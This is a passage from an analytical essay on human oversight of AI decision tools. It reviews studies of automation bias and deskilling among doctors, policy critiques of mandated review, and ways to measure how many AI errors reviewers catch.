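These averages include three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the sound cases, they got about 62% right on the flawed ones, since 90.5% and 62% average roughly 76%. Wrong advice therefore misled them in some cases, but they still reached the right diagnosis in most. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

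*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with mammograms that found a much stronger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 images for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
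|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, but neither has a group without AI, so they can't show whether doctors would be better off without such a tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Participants were much more likely to make an accurate decision with correct advice than with no advice, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone.

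Both experiments also included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, in half of the doctors' cases and 30% of the later mammograms. Doctors who meet an error every few minutes may become suspicious. Research that US crash investigators cited after the Uber safety operator's crash suggests that people do worse when failures are rare. Neither experiment varied the error rate, so the results may overstate the share of errors people would catch when a system is wrong once in a thousand cases.

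### Do doctors lose skill by using AI?

A doctor can correct an AI system only if she can still do the task well enough to recognise its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres used it only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors became used to it.

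Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% across 648 examinations done without AI. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed during those months could have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for the later patients being slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera. If the doctors were busier that winter and hurried, they would have found fewer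 adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

A more recent study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven inexperienced doctors found such polyps in more examinations while using AI. After its removal, they did neither better nor worse than before AI, after adjustment for differences between patients.

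The Norwegian study had a stronger design, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through each phase. It still can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. Loss of skill is plausible but unproven. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing what the AI missed, the skill that matters most for oversight.

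### Ben Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing out that an official reviews its output, when it should have repaired or rejected the system.

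Green also argued that oversight shifts public blame for errors to the official who approved the output, although the agency chose the software and the vendor built it. The Uber safety operator was convicted, but the company was not. The Dutch officials reviewed benefit applications without knowing why the model had selected them.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would also have to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. The public could then examine and reject the justification before the agency starts. In a policy brief on the EU AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly proposes using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case.

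The experiments support Green's first point for many tasks, but not all. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't promise human review.

One difficulty with his proposal is that officials who decide without software rarely have to prove their accuracy, so a strict test for new systems could leave people with slower and less accurate decisions. An agency could avoid this by comparing the software and its reviewers with the officials who now decide alone. The demand for evidence seems right to me as part of that comparison, not as a formality or a veto.

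### Designing oversight that could work

One reply to Green is to specify what an overseer needs. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions: enough causal power to change the system's behavior or its effects, enough access to the relevant facts, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

A loan officer meets the first condition if she can stop a refusal, and the second if she can see the applicant's payslips as well as the score. She may fail the third if she is exhausted after reading 200 files, and the fourth if her bonus depends on clearing the queue. Many of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment arguably had the power and information to avoid discrimination, but lacked the intention.

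The conditions help an organisation find out why its oversight fails. They don't fully answer Green, because an overseer can meet all four and still miss most errors. The organisation also has to measure what she catches.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with a similar problem by holding elections and letting courts review officials' decisions, and people can trust the government partly because these checks exist. Laux derives six principles for overseers from this idea. In a benefits office, they might work as follows:

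- **Justification:** the office explains why it uses the software and why a person reviews it.
- **Periodical mandates:** a reviewer's appointment expires, and the office checks her record before renewing it.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide difficult cases together.
- **Limited competence:** a reviewer can correct decisions but can't rewrite the rules.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can challenge her decisions in court.
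- **Transparency:** the office publishes how often reviewers override the software.

Although their conclusions differ, Laux and Green both want the institution to justify itself. Laux would keep the human overseer and add people to check the overseer's work. This requires staff and time, and the experiments tested individual reviewers, so they can't show whether such an institution would catch more errors.

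### Testing the remedies

The doctors in Pakistan still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. Since all of them had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Giving 50 reviewers a course of that length would take 1,000 working hours, so an organisation should test whether it helps. Professional experience seems to offer some protection, as it did with the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among more highly trained participants in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, but the estimate is rough because the group was so small.

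*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better in experiments that told participants the correct outcome. Explanations of the AI output were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. This is only a correlation between experiments, but it makes sense, since a reviewer can't learn which explanations to distrust if she never finds out which were wrong.

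Better evidence supports showing people how uncertain an output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the accuracy of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't see this information, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

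The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The researchers also planted the errors, so other models may have spotted them easily. Models trained on similar data may share a mistake that wasn't planted, and the light would then be green when the doctor most needs a warning. The method requires three extra model runs per case, which probably cost little compared with a doctor's time.

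Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI output, so it doesn't influence their first judgement. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American doctors. Doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support deciding first. Both groups did better than doctors using only conventional resources, who scored 75%.

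Deciding first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Doctors who followed the instructions throughout took 723 seconds, 92 more than the 631. For someone with 30 cases a day, that difference adds up to 46 minutes.

The AI may also have been influenced by the doctors. When it received a doctor's answer first, its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A designer could prevent this by hiding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished. The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't settle whether deciding first helps people reject wrong advice, which is the main reason to have them decide first.

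Organisations can also plant known errors among real cases to keep reviewers alert. The trials in Pakistan used planted errors to assess doctors, but did not test whether regular planting makes people more vigilant. It might, because reviewers would encounter errors more often and could get immediate feedback. If one case in 50 is planted, reviewers have about 2% more work. Somebody must also make sure that planted errors never reach a patient or customer.

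Adding a second reviewer takes the most staff time of the remedies, and none of these trials tested it directly. If each case takes three minutes, reviewing all 1,000 cases a second time adds 50 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest 100 adds five. The mammogram results suggest that the second reviewer should not see the AI output at first, since the same wrong suggestion could mislead both reviewers.

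### How an organisation can measure its own overseers

An organisation needs to measure both the share of known errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The first figure is useless alone, because a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error.

Suppose an insurer uses software to assess claims, and a team of reviewers can override it. Over several months, the insurer plants 100 wrong outputs among the real ones and has experts identify 400 correct outputs. The reviewers override 62 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the correct ones, so their catch rate is 62% and their false override rate is 5%.

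By the same confidence interval formula as for the X-ray device, the insurer's true catch rate probably lies between 52% and 72%, and its false override rate between 3% and 7%. For a catch rate near 50%, the number of known errors affects the margin as follows:

| Known errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 percentage points |
| 400 | ±5 percentage points |

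About 100 known errors are enough to tell a good team from a poor one, but not to judge individuals, since each of five reviewers would see only 20. The insurer would need several hundred errors each year to detect a year-to-year change of a few percentage points.

Whether these reviewers make decisions more accurate depends on how often the software is wrong. Assume that when they override an error, they replace it with the right answer:

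| Per 1,000 claims | Software wrong in 3% | Software wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without reviewers | 30 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | about 11 | 76 |
| Correct outputs they wrongly override | about 49 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions with reviewers | about 60 | 116 |

With the better software, the reviewers catch most of the errors but still double the number of wrong decisions. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review improves accuracy only if the software's error rate is above *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 7.5% here. This may help explain why combinations of people and AI did worse in experiments where the AI was better than people. The insurer might still want the reviewers if the software's errors are much more harmful than theirs. For example, if each software error does ten times as much damage as a reviewer's, catching 19 of them outweighs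 creating 49 smaller mistakes.

Planting errors takes much less work than finding real ones. If the software is wrong in 3% of claims, experts would have to recheck about 3,300 to find 100 errors. The planted errors should be copies of mistakes the software has made, since reviewers may easily spot an absurd one. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which claims contain them. The insurer could also have reviewers assess a few claims each month without AI, to see whether they are losing skill.

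These experiments require someone to know the right answer. An expert can usually tell whether software misread a hospital bill, but experts may disagree about whether a hiring recommendation was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that such disagreement makes it hard to establish that automation bias has influenced a reviewer. For such decisions, an employer could have several experts judge a sample of cases independently and measure reviewers only on those where the experts agree. The catch rate would then cover only clear errors, and the employer would still have to decide who settles the disputed cases.
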